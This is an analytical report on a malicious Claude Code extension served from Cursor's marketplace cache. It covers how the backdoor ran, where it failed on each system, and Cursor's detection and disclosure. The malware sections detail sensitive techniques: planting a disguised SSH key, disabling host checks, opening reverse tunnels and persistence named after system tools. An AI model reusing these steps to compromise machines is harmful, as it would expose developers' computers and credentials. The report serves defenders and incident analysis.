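Cursor's account contradicts OpenSourceMalware's statement that the malicious version was on Open VSX, but supports the project's warning that the sample's origin was uncertain. It also removes the reason for suspecting the Anthropic employee, because permission to publish on Open VSX is irrelevant to an attack that bypassed it. Nothing in the account implicates the employee.

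Phorion identified the right marketplace after its correction. Its claim about Anthropic's account probably described how the extension looked in the editor. Cursor doesn't mention any misuse of an Anthropic account, and an attacker who could write to the cache didn't need one. The tampered package replaced a genuine one and had the genuine publisher's details, so it would have appeared with Anthropic's name and verified mark.

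Cursor's account matches what Anthropic's employee had written two weeks earlier. Cursor also admitted that its own system delivered the malware, which it had little reason to do if Anthropic or the Eclipse Foundation was at fault. Cursor hasn't published the logs behind its account or explained how it ruled out Open VSX. Still, the case that the cache was tampered with is strong, and no evidence in the early reports favours a breach at Anthropic over that explanation.

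### Whether Cursor checked signatures

A suitable check in the editor could have caught the tampering. Comparing the package's hash with one from the same cache would be weak, because an attacker who can replace the package may be able to replace the hash too. A digital signature is stronger because the signer uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and an attacker who changes the file can't produce a valid new signature without that key.

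Microsoft's marketplace signs every extension at publication, and VS Code by default verifies the signature at installation (Microsoft, 2025). The check covers the package's integrity and source. Cursor is a fork of VS Code, so it could inherit the code for this check, but it gets its packages from a different marketplace and would need another source of signatures.

Bug reports on Cursor's forum show that at least some earlier versions tried to check extensions' signatures. In Cursor 2.5.20, an extension for Jupyter, a tool for interactive programming, failed to install because of a bad signature file. *Ms-toolsai.jupyter extension fails to install via CLI/UI* traces the file to Cursor's own marketplace server. The file should have been a zip archive but contained only 64 bytes of plain text. The installer couldn't open it, so it undid the whole installation, including other extensions it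 had already unpacked.

A similar failure affected dev containers, isolated environments where developers run their code. According to *Extensions Fail to Install in Dev Containers*, the module that verifies signatures was missing from the part of Cursor that runs inside the container. Cursor then tried to download signature files, received invalid data for Microsoft's Python extension, retried twice and cancelled the installation. Another user, in *Signature verification was not executed*, still saw the error in the thread's title after reinstalling Cursor.

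These reports suggest that Cursor refused to install an extension when it couldn't complete the check. If the same rule applied on October 29, the attacker's packages must have come with signatures that the editor accepted. The reports don't establish that it did, because Cursor had moved to version 3 by early November and could have changed or relaxed the check in the meantime, especially if it kept blocking legitimate extensions. In the Jupyter and dev container cases, the installer also failed before it could compare a signature with a package, so those cases don't show how Cursor treated a readable signature that didn't match.

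Whether a signature check would have blocked the malicious copies also depends on who signed the packages. If Anthropic or Open VSX had signed the original package and the editor had required that signature, the extra 66 lines would have caused a mismatch and the installation would have failed. If Cursor's marketplace signed whatever was in its cache, it might have signed the attacker's package too, and the check would have passed. The Jupyter report shows that the signature file came from Cursor's server, but not who signed it.

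Cursor's two public statements don't make clear whether the editor checked extension signatures or hashes on October 29. In the November update, Cursor says no "release signing keys" were exposed, but that passage is about the Cursor app and its official updates, so it probably refers to the keys for the app itself. Cursor doesn't report that any editor rejected a tampered package, and it treats everyone who requested one as a potential recipient. Either the editor made no such check or the check could not be relied on to stop these packages.

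Cursor reports that it later validated every other extension in its marketplace as authentic, but it doesn't describe how. The obvious method is to compare the hash of each stored package with that of the original on Open VSX. On October 29, the hashes of the tampered copies of Claude Code would not have matched.

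## What the malicious code did on a computer, and where it failed

The 66 malicious lines were meant to let the attacker log in to a developer's computer at any time. On most computers this failed because the code couldn't turn on the SSH service. The code still added the attacker's key, installed files that ran at startup and sent the attacker a description of the computer. On a Mac that already accepted SSH logins, the backdoor could work in full.

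The most useful public analyses of the code are Hall's, which concentrates on Macs, and OpenSourceMalware's, which covers all three operating systems. Both date from October 30, as does Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Cursor's notice describes the same stages more briefly.

### Running as soon as the extension loaded

To start an extension, the editor loads its main file and then calls its activation function, which begins the extension's real work. Any code outside a function runs while the file loads. The attacker's code was in a function that the file called as it loaded, so it ran before Claude Code's own activation. According to OpenSourceMalware, the editor loads the Claude Code extension shortly after the editor starts, and also when the user opens Claude's panel.

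The malware needed no extra software to start. Extensions are JavaScript programs that run on Node.js, which comes with modules for reading files, starting other programs and making network requests. The attacker used six of these modules.

The package also had no installation scripts. Malicious JavaScript packages often use such scripts to run code during installation, and security tools check for this. Here, the malicious code did not run until the editor loaded the extension, so a copy that was never loaded did no harm.

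Very little could go wrong at this stage, and the attacker had made the code ignore nearly all later errors. If an operation failed, the user saw no message, the next stage ran anyway, and Claude Code then loaded normally. The code built the rest of the backdoor even when an essential part was missing, which is why so many computers could end up with an incomplete backdoor.

### Details of the computer and its user

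The malware first collected the computer's name, the user's account name, the operating system, the processor type, and the locations of the home folder and the folder in which the program was running. It also read the email address in the user's settings for Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. That address is often a work address, so it can identify the developer's employer. Focused Hunts' *Tampered Claude Code Extension in the Cursor Marketplace Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), a guide for security teams based on Cursor's notice, points out that these details amount to a list of the companies and developers the attacker had reached.

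The malware then searched the environment variables for names containing KEY, TOKEN, SECRET, PASS, AWS (Amazon's cloud service) or GCP (Google's). It recorded up to 40 matching names, but not their values. An attacker who saw the name `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, for instance, would learn that the developer probably had a key to an Amazon cloud account, but not the key itself.

The attacker took the names of environment variables but not their values, which is strange because a program can read both just as easily. Perhaps the attacker worried that security software would notice passwords leaving the computer in unencrypted traffic, or planned to log in later and collect them from the most promising computers. Where the backdoor failed, the attacker had only the names of some credentials, which spared many people a much worse outcome.

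### The attacker's SSH key

Next, the malware added a public key to the user's `authorized_keys` file, creating the file and its folder if necessary. It also set permissions so that only the user could change the file or folder. An SSH service normally ignores a key file that other users can edit, so this made the key more likely to work.

The attacker labeled the key `svc-telemetry`. "Svc" is a common abbreviation for "service", and telemetry is the usage data that many programs send to their makers, so someone glancing through the file might take the key for part of a company's monitoring system. The malware ran every time the editor loaded the extension. To avoid adding the key twice, it left the file unchanged if `svc-telemetry` already appeared anywhere in it.

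This stage needed no special permissions, so it would have worked on almost any computer.

### Trying to switch on the SSH service

The backdoor usually failed at this step because switching on the SSH service requires administrator rights on all three operating systems, and Hall found that the code had no exploit for gaining them. Two programming errors made failure even more likely.

A setting called Remote Login controls the SSH service on a Mac. Apple's command-line tool for checking or changing this setting requires administrator rights for both. The malware first tried to check the setting without those rights, and the tool refused and printed a message that the user needed administrator access.

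A command-line tool also returns a number when it finishes, and zero conventionally means success. Apple's tool returns zero even after this refusal, so the malware treated the error message as a normal answer and searched it for the word "Off". It would try to switch on Remote Login only if it found that word. The error message doesn't contain it, so the malware moved on as if Remote Login were already on.

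OpenSourceMalware instead says that the code checks whether Remote Login is on and switches it on if it is off. The attacker clearly intended this, and the code appears to do it if you assume the check works. Hall shows what Apple's tool returns to an ordinary user, so Hall's account is the better guide to what happened on people's Macs.

Even without the error, the attacker would have gained access to few additional Macs. The next command would have requested administrator rights in a mode that never prompts for a password, presumably because an unexpected prompt would have alerted the user. That mode works only if the user has entered the password recently or has set up the Mac to grant those rights without one. Some developers use that setup, and the error probably protected them.

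The attacker may have had a chance to notice the mistake. The malware saved the reply from Apple's tool with the other details it gathered, and Cursor says the beacon included the backdoor's status. The first reports from ordinary Macs would then have contained an error message where the attacker expected "On" or "Off". But all four packages on Cursor's list contain the same malicious code, so none of them fixes the mistake.

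The error on Windows was simpler. The SSH service there is an optional component, and the malware tried to install it, start it and set it to start automatically. The commands for this were in PowerShell, Windows' command language, but the malware passed them through a helper function that opens a Unix shell from a fixed location. Macs and Linux computers have a shell in that location, but a standard Windows PC doesn't, so the commands never reached PowerShell. The attacker had probably written the helper for the other two systems and never tried it on Windows.

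The malware contained several ways to start the SSH service on Linux, because distributions name and manage it differently. These also need administrator rights. But Linux computers are more likely to be running the service already, since SSH is the usual way to manage a Linux server. The backdoor might therefore have worked better on Linux than on the systems the attacker targeted. However, Cursor lists no tampered packages for Linux, so the Linux instructions probably never ran on a user's computer.

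### The reverse tunnel

The malware then opened an SSH connection from the developer's computer to the attacker's server, so that the attacker could connect back through it.

This connection used a second pair of keys. The attacker's server had to recognise infected computers, so every tampered package contained a private key for logging in to it as the user `tunnel`. The malware copied this key into a temporary file before connecting. The first pair let the attacker log in to the developer's computer, which now held the public key, while the attacker kept the private one. Anyone who unpacked the extension could copy the tunnel key, but they couldn't use it to log in to the infected computers.

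When an SSH program connects to a server for the first time, it normally shows the user the server's fingerprint and waits for confirmation. The malware turned this check off, so the user saw no prompt. It also kept the program from adding the attacker's server to the user's list of known servers, where someone might have noticed it later.

For each infected computer, the malware sent the server a request to choose a port and accept connections to that port from anywhere on the internet. OpenSourceMalware explains that the server's settings determined whether it accepted the request. If it did, strangers too could have reached the infected computer's SSH service, although they would still have needed a key or password to log in.

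The attacker set up the tunnel to reconnect if the connection dropped. Cursor lists settings that make the SSH program test the connection every 30 seconds and close it after three tests without a reply. A script then waited about 60 seconds and connected again. A laptop that went to sleep or changed Wi-Fi networks would therefore have reconnected soon after it was back online.

Opening the tunnel doesn't require administrator rights. It works even if the SSH service is off, because the tunnel connects to port 22 only when someone tries to use it. A firewall that blocked outgoing SSH connections could have stopped the tunnel.

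### Starting again after a restart

The attacker installed separate scripts in the user's folders, along with a way to start them, so the attack could continue even if the user replaced the extension and restarted the computer. The method differed by operating system.

| System | What started the tunnel again | When | Administrator rights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | A LaunchAgent called `com.apple.sysmond` | At login, and whenever the script stopped | No |
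| Windows, first attempt | A scheduled task called `SysMon` | When the computer started | Yes |
| Windows, fallback | A file called `sysmon.cmd` in the Startup folder | At login | No |
| Linux | An entry in the user's list of scheduled jobs | When the computer started | No |

A LaunchAgent is a file that tells macOS to run a program for a particular user. On Windows, the malware first tried to create a task that would run as SYSTEM, a built-in account with more power than any ordinary user. If it couldn't confirm that this had worked, it used the Startup folder, which any user can write to, so a lack of administrator rights prevented only the first attempt.

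The names imitate real software. macOS has a background program called `sysmond`, and Microsoft offers a well-known monitoring tool called Sysmon. The Apple-like name might fool someone reading a list of background programs, but the malware put its file in the user's own folder, where Apple doesn't keep its system files.

These scripts only reopened the tunnel. They didn't try again to switch on the SSH service and didn't collect more details about the computer. But they could keep working without the extension, which is why Cursor warned that uninstalling it may not be enough.

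### The beacon

About a second and a half after it started, the malware looked up the computer's public internet address through two ordinary web services. It then sent everything it had collected to the attacker's server.

The beacon contained no passwords, but it gave the attacker the account name, which was needed along with a key to log in over SSH. It also included the results of the earlier stages, so the attacker wouldn't have had to try every tunnel to find the ones that might work.

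The malware sent this report without encryption to port 8099, which websites rarely use. A company firewall that let through only normal web traffic would have blocked it. The malware also sent a copy to port 8099 on the developer's own computer, where usually nothing would receive it. The attacker might have left this in after testing the server and the malware on one machine.

According to OpenSourceMalware, the malware ignored the server's replies to its beacons, so the attacker couldn't use them to change its behaviour. It also downloaded no further programs. This limited what could happen on a computer where the SSH login failed. Where the login worked, the attacker didn't need the malware to take instructions, because they could type commands themselves.

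### A Mac with Remote Login off

Macs normally come this way, so it was probably the most common case among affected Mac users. The malware added the key, installed the LaunchAgent and its scripts, opened the tunnel and sent the beacon. But an attacker who tried to use the tunnel would have reached a closed port and been unable to log in.

It made no difference if the owner had an administrator account, as many people do on their own Macs. A program doesn't get administrator rights just because its user could approve a request for them, so Cursor and the extension would still have run without those rights.

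The Mac remained at risk while the tunnel was running. If its owner had switched on Remote Login that afternoon, perhaps to copy files from another computer, the backdoor would have been complete without the attacker changing anything.

### A Mac with Remote Login already on

The malware had the same flaw here, but the assumption it relied on happened to be correct. The SSH service was running, the attacker's key was in the file and the tunnel led to the right port. Hall concludes that the backdoor on such a Mac was "ready and waiting".

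The attacker could have logged in as that user without a password if the tunnel connected and Remote Login was open to that account (macOS lets the owner limit it to certain users). They would not have had administrator rights, but they could have read the developer's files and looked for the values of the variables named in the beacon. The developer might also have had SSH keys for other computers, such as a company's servers.

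People turn on Remote Login to reach their Mac from another computer. It's also common on Macs that build and test software for a team, which often have no screen attached. The tunnel went around the router or firewall that may have made the owners feel safe.

Hall's conclusion follows from how the code works. It is strong evidence that the attacker could have logged in to these Macs, but doesn't establish that they did.

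### An ordinary Windows user

On a typical Windows PC, the SSH service wasn't installed, and the malware's call to a Unix shell was enough to make its attempt to install the service fail. Correcting the call wouldn't have helped the attacker, because Windows would have refused the installation without administrator rights.

The PC still had the attacker's key in the user's SSH folder. The scheduled task would have failed for lack of rights, so the malware would have put its file in the Startup folder to reopen the tunnel at each login. The malware also tried to send the beacon. The attacker could not have logged in through the tunnel, because nothing on the PC was listening for SSH connections.

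Some Windows developers do run the SSH service, and whether the attacker could have logged in to their PCs depends on the type of account. For a standard account, the service reads the key file in the user's own folder, where the malware had put its key, so the attacker could have logged in. For members of the Administrators group, Windows by default ignores that file and reads a shared one in a system folder. Cursor's instructions for checking a PC cover both files, but its list of traces includes only the user's own. If the malware never wrote to the shared file, the attacker's key wouldn't have worked for an administrator's account. Many developers use such an account on their own PCs, so this default may have protected some of them.

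### Cursor started as administrator

Cursor's extensions have administrator rights if Cursor itself has them. On a Mac, a user generally has to start Cursor with a special terminal command to give it these rights. On Windows, a user can choose "Run as administrator" from a menu, and some people do this to get past a permission problem.

On a Mac, these rights would have accidentally corrected the attacker's mistake. Apple's tool would have given a proper answer, the malware would have found the word "Off", and its next command would have had the rights to switch on Remote Login. With the key and tunnel also in place, the attacker could then have logged in. Recent versions of macOS might still have blocked the change, because they let a command-line tool change Remote Login only if the program running it has Full Disk Access, a separate permission that users grant in the system settings. Many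 developers, but not all, have granted it to their terminal program, so the attack would probably have worked on some of these Macs and failed on others.

On Windows, administrator rights would have helped the attacker less. The malware could have created its SYSTEM task, so the tunnel would have opened when the PC started, before anyone logged in. But the call to a Unix shell would still have failed, and the SSH service would have stayed off. By Hall's account of the code, the attacker could not have logged in to a standard Windows PC even then, unless its owner had already set up the SSH service. A PC with Unix tools in exactly the right folder might have been an exception, since Hall says only that the command wouldn't get far on a standard installation.

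### Cursor's "highly unusual circumstances"

Cursor's first notice lists the key, the SSH service and the tunnel together. It says that errors in the malicious code meant "this step would fail" except in "highly unusual circumstances where Cursor was started with administrator privileges".

This is roughly right about switching on the SSH service, but not about the key or the tunnel. Adding the key didn't require administrator rights, and the notice itself says a few lines later that the extension still added it. The tunnel could connect, even if it led nowhere.

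More seriously, readers would take the sentence to mean that the attacker could log in only if Cursor had started as administrator. But if a Mac already had Remote Login on, the malware didn't need to switch it on, so its failure to do so didn't protect that Mac. Further down, Cursor says more carefully that on most Macs and Windows PCs the extension lacked permission to switch on the service, so the attacker "could not have logged in through the tunnel". That conclusion also holds only if the service was off.

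No one has published figures for how many affected Macs had Remote Login on. It was surely a minority, but "highly unusual" is a poor description of logging in to one's own Mac from another computer. That is normal for a developer, and probably much more common than running an editor with administrator rights.

If anything, Cursor's statement seems too pessimistic about Windows, where the Unix shell error would normally have stopped the malware even if it had administrator rights. Cursor may have been thinking mainly of Macs, or may have preferred not to rely on that error.

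Cursor also overstates how much the attacker's errors protected people. The attacker could not log in to most people's computers because the extension lacked administrator rights, and better code would not have changed that. The errors mattered mainly on Macs that grant those rights without a password and on Windows PCs where Cursor was running as administrator.

In its October 30 update to the notice, Cursor repeats the statement and still doesn't mention Macs with Remote Login turned on. Its advice is safer than its explanation, because it tells everyone who finds the attacker's key to clean the computer and replace the credentials it could reach, however they had started the editor. Cursor also warns that although the malware collected only the names of variables, the attacker might have obtained credentials later through the backdoor.

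### After the attacker's server went offline

The company hosting the attacker's server took it offline after Cursor contacted the company. This closed the open tunnels, and the beacons could no longer reach the server. The attacker could no longer connect through a tunnel, even to a Mac with Remote Login turned on.

The attacker couldn't simply move to another server, because the malware contained a fixed numerical internet address. If it had used a domain name, the attacker could have pointed the name at a new machine. They also couldn't send infected computers a new address, because the malware ignored replies. The scripts could only keep trying the old address, about once a minute, for as long as they remained on the computer.

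Leaving them there carries a small risk. Hosting companies reuse addresses, so another customer may eventually get this one. The malware had turned off the check on the server's identity, so the scripts would treat the new customer's machine as the attacker's. That customer would have no key to log in to the infected computers. But if the attacker somehow got the address back, they could set up the same service and use the old backdoor again.

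The key in `authorized_keys` is a more serious leftover because it doesn't depend on the tunnel. Focused Hunts notes that it works whenever the computer's SSH service can be reached. An attacker with the private key could use it from the same office network, or try it on a rented Mac that accepts SSH connections from the internet. The key has no expiry date, so it could become useful months later if the owner switched on Remote Login.

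Taking the server offline also couldn't undo what the attacker had already done. They still had the details from any beacon that had arrived. If they had logged in to a Mac during those hours, they could have copied its credentials or installed a different backdoor that used another server and wasn't on any list of files to delete.

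## How the attack was detected, stopped and disclosed

Cursor removed the tampered packages at about 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on October 29. It says it did so as soon as it detected them. It may already have known that an intruder had been in its internal systems. Cursor warned the public about the extension within a day, but it didn't describe the break-in behind it until November 13.

| Date and Pacific time | What happened |
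|---|---|
| Undated | Cursor's monitoring identifies unauthorised activity, and Cursor deactivates the key it had issued to Fireworks |
| October 29, 2:27 a.m. | Cursor's marketplace begins serving the tampered copies |
| October 29, 1:35 p.m. | Cursor removes them, then shuts down the whole extension marketplace |
| October 29 or 30 | Cursor publishes its first notice, with the marketplace back online and the attacker's server offline |
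| October 30, 2:26 a.m. | Socket reports that Cursor has removed the extension |
| October 30, 2:42 a.m. | OpenSourceMalware publishes its analysis |
| October 30, 11:30 a.m. | Cursor revises the notice |
| October 30, 6:03 p.m. | Microsoft publishes its analysis |
| November 1 | Cursor sees the attacker's last known activity and blocks it |
| November 13 | Cursor publishes its update, which traces the attack to the Fireworks key |

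### Who noticed the extension first

Cursor, Phorion and a person named Dean Hardcastle all noticed the malicious extension early, but it isn't clear who was first.

In its first notice, Cursor wrote that it removed the malicious version "immediately upon detection", which would mean it detected the extension shortly before 1:35 p.m., about 11 hours after the attack began. Cursor doesn't explain what alerted it. In the November update, it credits its monitoring systems with identifying "the unauthorized activity", but that passage is about the Fireworks key and the internal tools. The same monitoring may have caught the extension, or somebody outside the company may have reported it, though Cursor doesn't credit anyone in the revised notice.

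OpenSourceMalware thanks Hardcastle for alerting the project "when he saw this happen in real time". Taken literally, this means Hardcastle saw the malicious copies while Cursor was still serving them, but it could also mean he was following the news as it broke. OpenSourceMalware published its post 13 hours after the removal, so he could have alerted the project before or after Cursor acted.

Phorion also has a claim to discovering the backdoor. Hall writes that the company "detected" it, and its monitoring software could have found the malware on a customer's Mac without a tip. Hall's advisory mentions the removal, so Phorion published it after Cursor had acted, but Phorion may have seen the malware earlier, because analysing it takes time.

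Cursor is the only one of them with a known time, which is when the extension was removed. If someone else noticed the attack earlier, Hardcastle is the best candidate, because OpenSourceMalware's remark is the only evidence that anyone outside Cursor was watching during the attack.

The attacker's mistake with Remote Login may have made the malware slightly harder to spot. Hall points out that the command to switch on Remote Login never ran on an ordinary Mac, so it wouldn't appear in a log of the programs started there. Cursor lists that command as an indicator of compromise, but a security team that searched the log only for it would have found nothing, even if the attacker's key and LaunchAgent were on the Mac.

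### When Cursor discovered the break-in

In the November update, Cursor describes the attack in five numbered steps. They amount to this:

1. The attacker used the key exposed by Fireworks and reached Cursor's internal tools (no date).
2. Cursor's monitoring identified the unauthorised activity, and Cursor began to shut the attacker out (no date).
3. The attacker put the malicious extension in the marketplace cache (October 29).
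4. Cursor notified customers (from October 30).
5. Cursor blocked the last attacker activity it had seen (November 1).

If this order is chronological, Cursor discovered the intruder before the extension appeared and was still responding to the break-in when the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to reach the cache.

Deactivating the Fireworks key would not have prevented that, because the attacker had already copied the files. Cursor had to find and revoke each stolen credential separately, and says it replaced the exposed ones "highest risk first". A credential that could change what thousands of editors install should have been among the first replaced. So Cursor either didn't yet know that the attacker had it or didn't replace it in time.

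The dates support this reading, since all the dated steps occur in the order it implies. Cursor also says it found further access gradually and cut it off each time, which suggests that a search was already under way when the attacker turned to the marketplace.

But the steps clearly overlap. In its account of the discovery, Cursor also describes disabling services and later restoring them, and some of that work may well have happened after October 29. Cursor may have grouped everything about the internal break-in together. It also wrote on November 13 that it had been investigating "over the past two weeks", which puts the start at about October 30. In that case, Cursor may have discovered the attacker through the malicious extension, then traced the attack back from the cache to the internal tools and then to Fireworks.

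The first notice fits either version. Cursor wrote that it had identified an incident "today", referring to the extension. The company had also replaced its keys by then, which any company would do after someone tampered with its marketplace, whether or not it knew about an earlier intrusion.

The order of the steps makes an earlier discovery seem somewhat more likely, but it might have been only a few hours earlier. Cursor gives no date for the discovery in either version of the notice or in the update's account of the attack. The October breaches at Fireworks don't date it either, because Cursor could have noticed its own intruder at any point afterwards.

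Cursor says that disabling some of its services disrupted certain features for users, but not which features or when. A record of outages could help establish when Cursor began responding to the break-in. If those features stopped working before October 29, Cursor was probably already responding by that date.

### Removing the packages and shutting the marketplace

After removing the malicious version and blocking further downloads, Cursor took the whole extension marketplace offline. This was sensible even though Cursor knew of only one malicious extension. An attacker who could replace Anthropic's package in the cache might have been able to replace any other package there, and Cursor needed time to check.

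During the shutdown, Cursor users could not install or update extensions through the marketplace. The extensions they already had would have kept working, including any malicious copies. Users also couldn't get Anthropic's clean version, 2.1.314, through the marketplace until the marketplace reopened, so the shutdown had a small safety downside as well as being inconvenient.

Cursor reported in its first notice that it had replaced its keys, rebuilt the marketplace and brought it back online, so the shutdown lasted less than a day. It had also checked access to the marketplace and concluded that the attacker hadn't tampered with any other extension. It repeated this in November, but the first check was evidently hasty, since Cursor had missed the tampered copies of 2.1.312 in its first notice.

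### Taking down the attacker's server

The tunnels stayed open after the removal, until the hosting company took the attacker's server offline at Cursor's request.

Cursor said in its first notice that the server was down, but it hasn't said when the server went down. This matters most for people whose Macs had Remote Login on, because the attacker could have logged in to those Macs after 1:35 p.m., for as long as the server was running. Logs from after Cursor removed the extension are therefore worth checking too.

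### Disabling services and the activity on November 1

According to the November update, Cursor also temporarily disabled internal and product services "well beyond what the evidence required" and restored each one when it judged this safe. The disruption was probably worth it, because any service that accepted a stolen credential could have given the attacker another way in, and Cursor couldn't be sure that it had found every stolen credential.

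The attacker was still active after the server had gone offline and several security companies had published analyses of the malware. Cursor last saw activity on November 1, three days after it removed the extension, and blocked the attempt. Cursor doesn't say what the attacker tried to do, and it could have been as minor as a login with a password that no longer worked.

By November 13, Cursor had seen no further activity from the attacker for 12 days and wrote that it believed the incident was contained. That cautious wording is appropriate because Cursor could have missed some activity, and an attacker may wait longer than 12 days before acting again.

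### The date of the first notice

Cursor's statements give conflicting dates for its first public warning. The notice is dated October 29 and refers to the attack as happening "today". In the November update, Cursor first says it shared the news on October 29, but a few paragraphs later it gives the publication date as October 30.

Time zones may explain this. Midnight in UTC, the time standard that many computer systems use, was 5 p.m. in California, so a notice that Cursor published on Thursday evening would be dated October 30 in UTC. Cursor could plausibly have published it that late, since it had rebuilt the marketplace and arranged the server's takedown before it wrote the notice. At least the removal was public by 2:26 a.m. Pacific time on Friday, when Socket was reporting it.

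The delay would have mattered more in Europe than in California. A developer in London could have received the malware on Thursday morning and finished work before Cursor removed it at 8:35 p.m. London time. That developer would probably not have seen a warning until Friday.

### What changed in the revised notice

When Cursor revised the notice at 11:30 a.m. on October 30, it explained in a line at the bottom that it had updated the indicators of compromise and clarified the affected versions. It did not list two other changes there, both made in the same paragraph. It removed the statement that at most 5,000 users were affected and that it would contact them directly, and it added an assurance that Grok, Grok Bot and other SpaceX products were not affected.

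Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026), published on November 1, attributes the figure of 5,000 to the news site BleepingComputer and says that Cursor's notice gives no number. The revised notice gives none, but Cursor's first notice included the figure. Bot Mutiny notes that BleepingComputer also named only 2.1.313, so the site had probably read the first notice.

Cursor hasn't explained why it removed the figure. It had just added a second malicious version to its disclosure and may have wanted to count again. Cursor restored the same figure in November, but with the more careful wording that these users had "potentially received" the malware.

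### What users could learn, and when

From October 30, Cursor also contacted affected users and their team administrators directly, through emails and notices in the editor. This was important because many developers don't read a software company's blog, and the malicious extension appeared to work normally.

The October notices covered only the extension. The table compares them with the November update.

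| | First notice | Revised notice, October 30 | Update, November 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 2.1.313 | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 |
| Limit on the number of users | 5,000 | No figure | 5,000 |
| How the copies got into the marketplace | No explanation | No explanation | Through a stolen Cursor credential |
| The break-in at Cursor's internal tools | No mention | No mention | Described |
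| Exposed agent traces and support data | No mention | No mention | Described |
| Fireworks' part in the attack | No mention | No mention | Described |

The information missing from the October notices mattered to customers who had never installed the Claude Code extension, because some of them had credentials in the stolen agent traces or in messages to Cursor's support team. The notices gave them no reason to replace those credentials. If they had followed Cursor's instructions for checking a computer, they would have correctly concluded that their machine was not affected, but they would not have learned that their credentials were at risk.

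Cursor emailed team administrators a list of the exposed keys they needed to replace. It also asked the services that had issued the keys to revoke them, which would have protected even customers who ignored the email. Cursor doesn't say when it sent the emails. If customers received them in the first days, the lack of a public explanation did them little harm, but if they had to wait until mid-November, anyone holding the stolen keys had two more weeks to use them.

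Cursor had reasons to wait before publishing a full account. The attacker was active until November 1 and could have learned from it which stolen credentials Cursor had found. Early findings can also be wrong, as the mistakes in the first notice showed. These reasons are less convincing after November 1, and they never applied to a general warning. If Cursor knew in October that the attacker had also reached some older data, it could have told users then without naming any systems.

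On November 10, Claims Journal carried the Fireworks statement that named Cursor but didn't mention the malicious extension.

### The November update and the response to it

Cursor apologised in the update, writing that it "can and must do better". The revised October notice had contained no apology.

October headlines were mostly about the Claude Code extension and Cursor's marketplace, but the update made Fireworks much more prominent in November. Examples include Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) and Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026). Both headlines are accurate about how the attack began, but a reader who saw only the headlines could miss that the attacker had used Cursor's own tools and delivered the malware from Cursor's own servers.

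Lazzaroni (2026) calls the attack particularly sophisticated in *Cursor victime d'une cyberattaque*, whose full headline describes hackers infiltrating users' computers. Getting from a supplier's key to the marketplace did take skill or persistence, but the malware itself was much less sophisticated. "Infiltrating" is also too strong for most of the affected computers, since the attacker generally couldn't log in to them.

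David treats the attack mainly as a lesson about suppliers, alongside the incidents at Uber and Notion. The comparison is useful, but Cursor's case went further because it ended in an attack on users' computers.

Cursor's list of the measures it had taken by November 13 includes hiring outside forensics experts but doesn't mention the police or any regulator. Cursor may still have contacted them, since companies don't always announce such contacts. It also promised to contact customers directly if it found anything more that affected them, so it could share later findings with those customers without publishing them on its blog. On November 20, Rojas was still quoting the November 13 update to explain how the malicious copies had got into the marketplace.

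## How many people were affected, and in what way

Cursor's figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on how many people received a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension, and it doesn't show how many of the backdoors worked. Other people had data or credentials stolen in the earlier break-in, and Cursor gives only percentages for part of that group.

### What the figure of 5,000 counts

In its first notice, Cursor wrote that "at most 5,000 users were affected". Further down, it told readers to look for the attacker's SSH key and said that a machine with the key was "impacted". These are different tests, because someone whose editor downloaded the extension but never loaded it could be among the 5,000 without having the key.

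The November wording is more precise. Cursor applies the same upper limit to users who requested particular cached copies of the extension from its marketplace that day, and says only that they "potentially received" the malware. Cursor apparently worked from records of requests to the marketplace cache. These can show which file an editor requested and when, but not what happened to it afterwards.

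The number of tampered copies delivered may be well below 5,000. They were available for about 11 hours, so if Cursor counted requests from the whole of October 29, its count includes some people who got a genuine copy. Cursor may also have counted requests for the Linux packages, which aren't on its list of tampered files.

Cursor gave the same upper limit on requests when it had named one malicious version and after it had named two. The second version should have added some requests, so either Cursor rounded up generously the first time or its original count already covered both versions.

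The figure also counts users rather than computers, so a developer who updated the extension on a laptop and a desktop counts once but has two machines to check.

Contrary Research, which is run by an investment firm, put Cursor's daily users at more than 1 million in December 2025. Five thousand people would be less than 0.5% of that number.

News reports varied in how much they read into Cursor's figure of up to 5,000. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Affects Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (Maguire, 2026) called it an initial estimate of how many people "could have been affected", which is more careful than the headline. Rojas wrote that the attack exposed up to 5,000 developers to an "attempted" backdoor, which is close to what the figure supports.

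### From a request to a login

The attack had to pass through six stages before the attacker could get into a computer, and Cursor has published a number only for the first stage.

| Stage | Published number | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| The editor requested an affected version | At most 5,000 users | Cursor's server logs |
| The editor installed a tampered copy | None | The user's computer |
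| The malicious code ran | None | The user's computer and the attacker's server |
| The code added the key and the startup files | None | The user's computer and the attacker's server |
| The attacker could reach a working SSH service through the tunnel | None | The user's computer and the attacker's server |
| The attacker logged in | None | The user's computer and the attacker's server |

Some people who began downloading the tampered extension will not have run the malicious code. A download can fail, and VS Code usually keeps running the old version of an updated extension until the user restarts the extensions or the editor. If Cursor works the same way, a developer who left the editor open all day could have received the tampered copy and later replaced it with Anthropic's clean version without running the malware.

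The code needed no special permissions to add the key and the startup files, so it should have left them on nearly every computer where it ran. Most of those computers would also have sent the attacker their beacon, and that disclosure is probably the most common harm the extension caused.

The largest drop comes at the fifth stage, because the malware usually couldn't switch on the SSH service. The computers that remained were mostly those where the service was already running, and nobody has published what share of infected computers they made up. As an illustration, if 5,000 computers were infected, the attacker could log in to 100 of them at a share of 2%, or 500 at 10%. The backdoor could therefore have worked on a considerable number of computers even though it failed on most.

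The fifth number could also have grown for as long as the attacker's server was running, if more Mac owners turned on Remote Login.

Cursor can't easily fill in the table from its own records. The check it published for users prints the result on their own screen, so Cursor learns it only if they report it. A company with monitoring software on its developers' computers could count only its own cases.

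The attacker's server would be a better source. A list of the beacons it received would give a good count of the third and fourth stages and a rough one of the fifth. Cursor doesn't say whether anyone kept a copy of the server's contents. Even a complete copy would miss computers whose firewalls had blocked the beacon.

### People whose data the attacker stole earlier

The break-in at Cursor's storage and internal tools affected people who may never have installed the Claude Code extension. Cursor gives two limits:

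- For people not using Privacy Mode, agent traces were exposed for fewer than 0.05% of users.
- Less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed.

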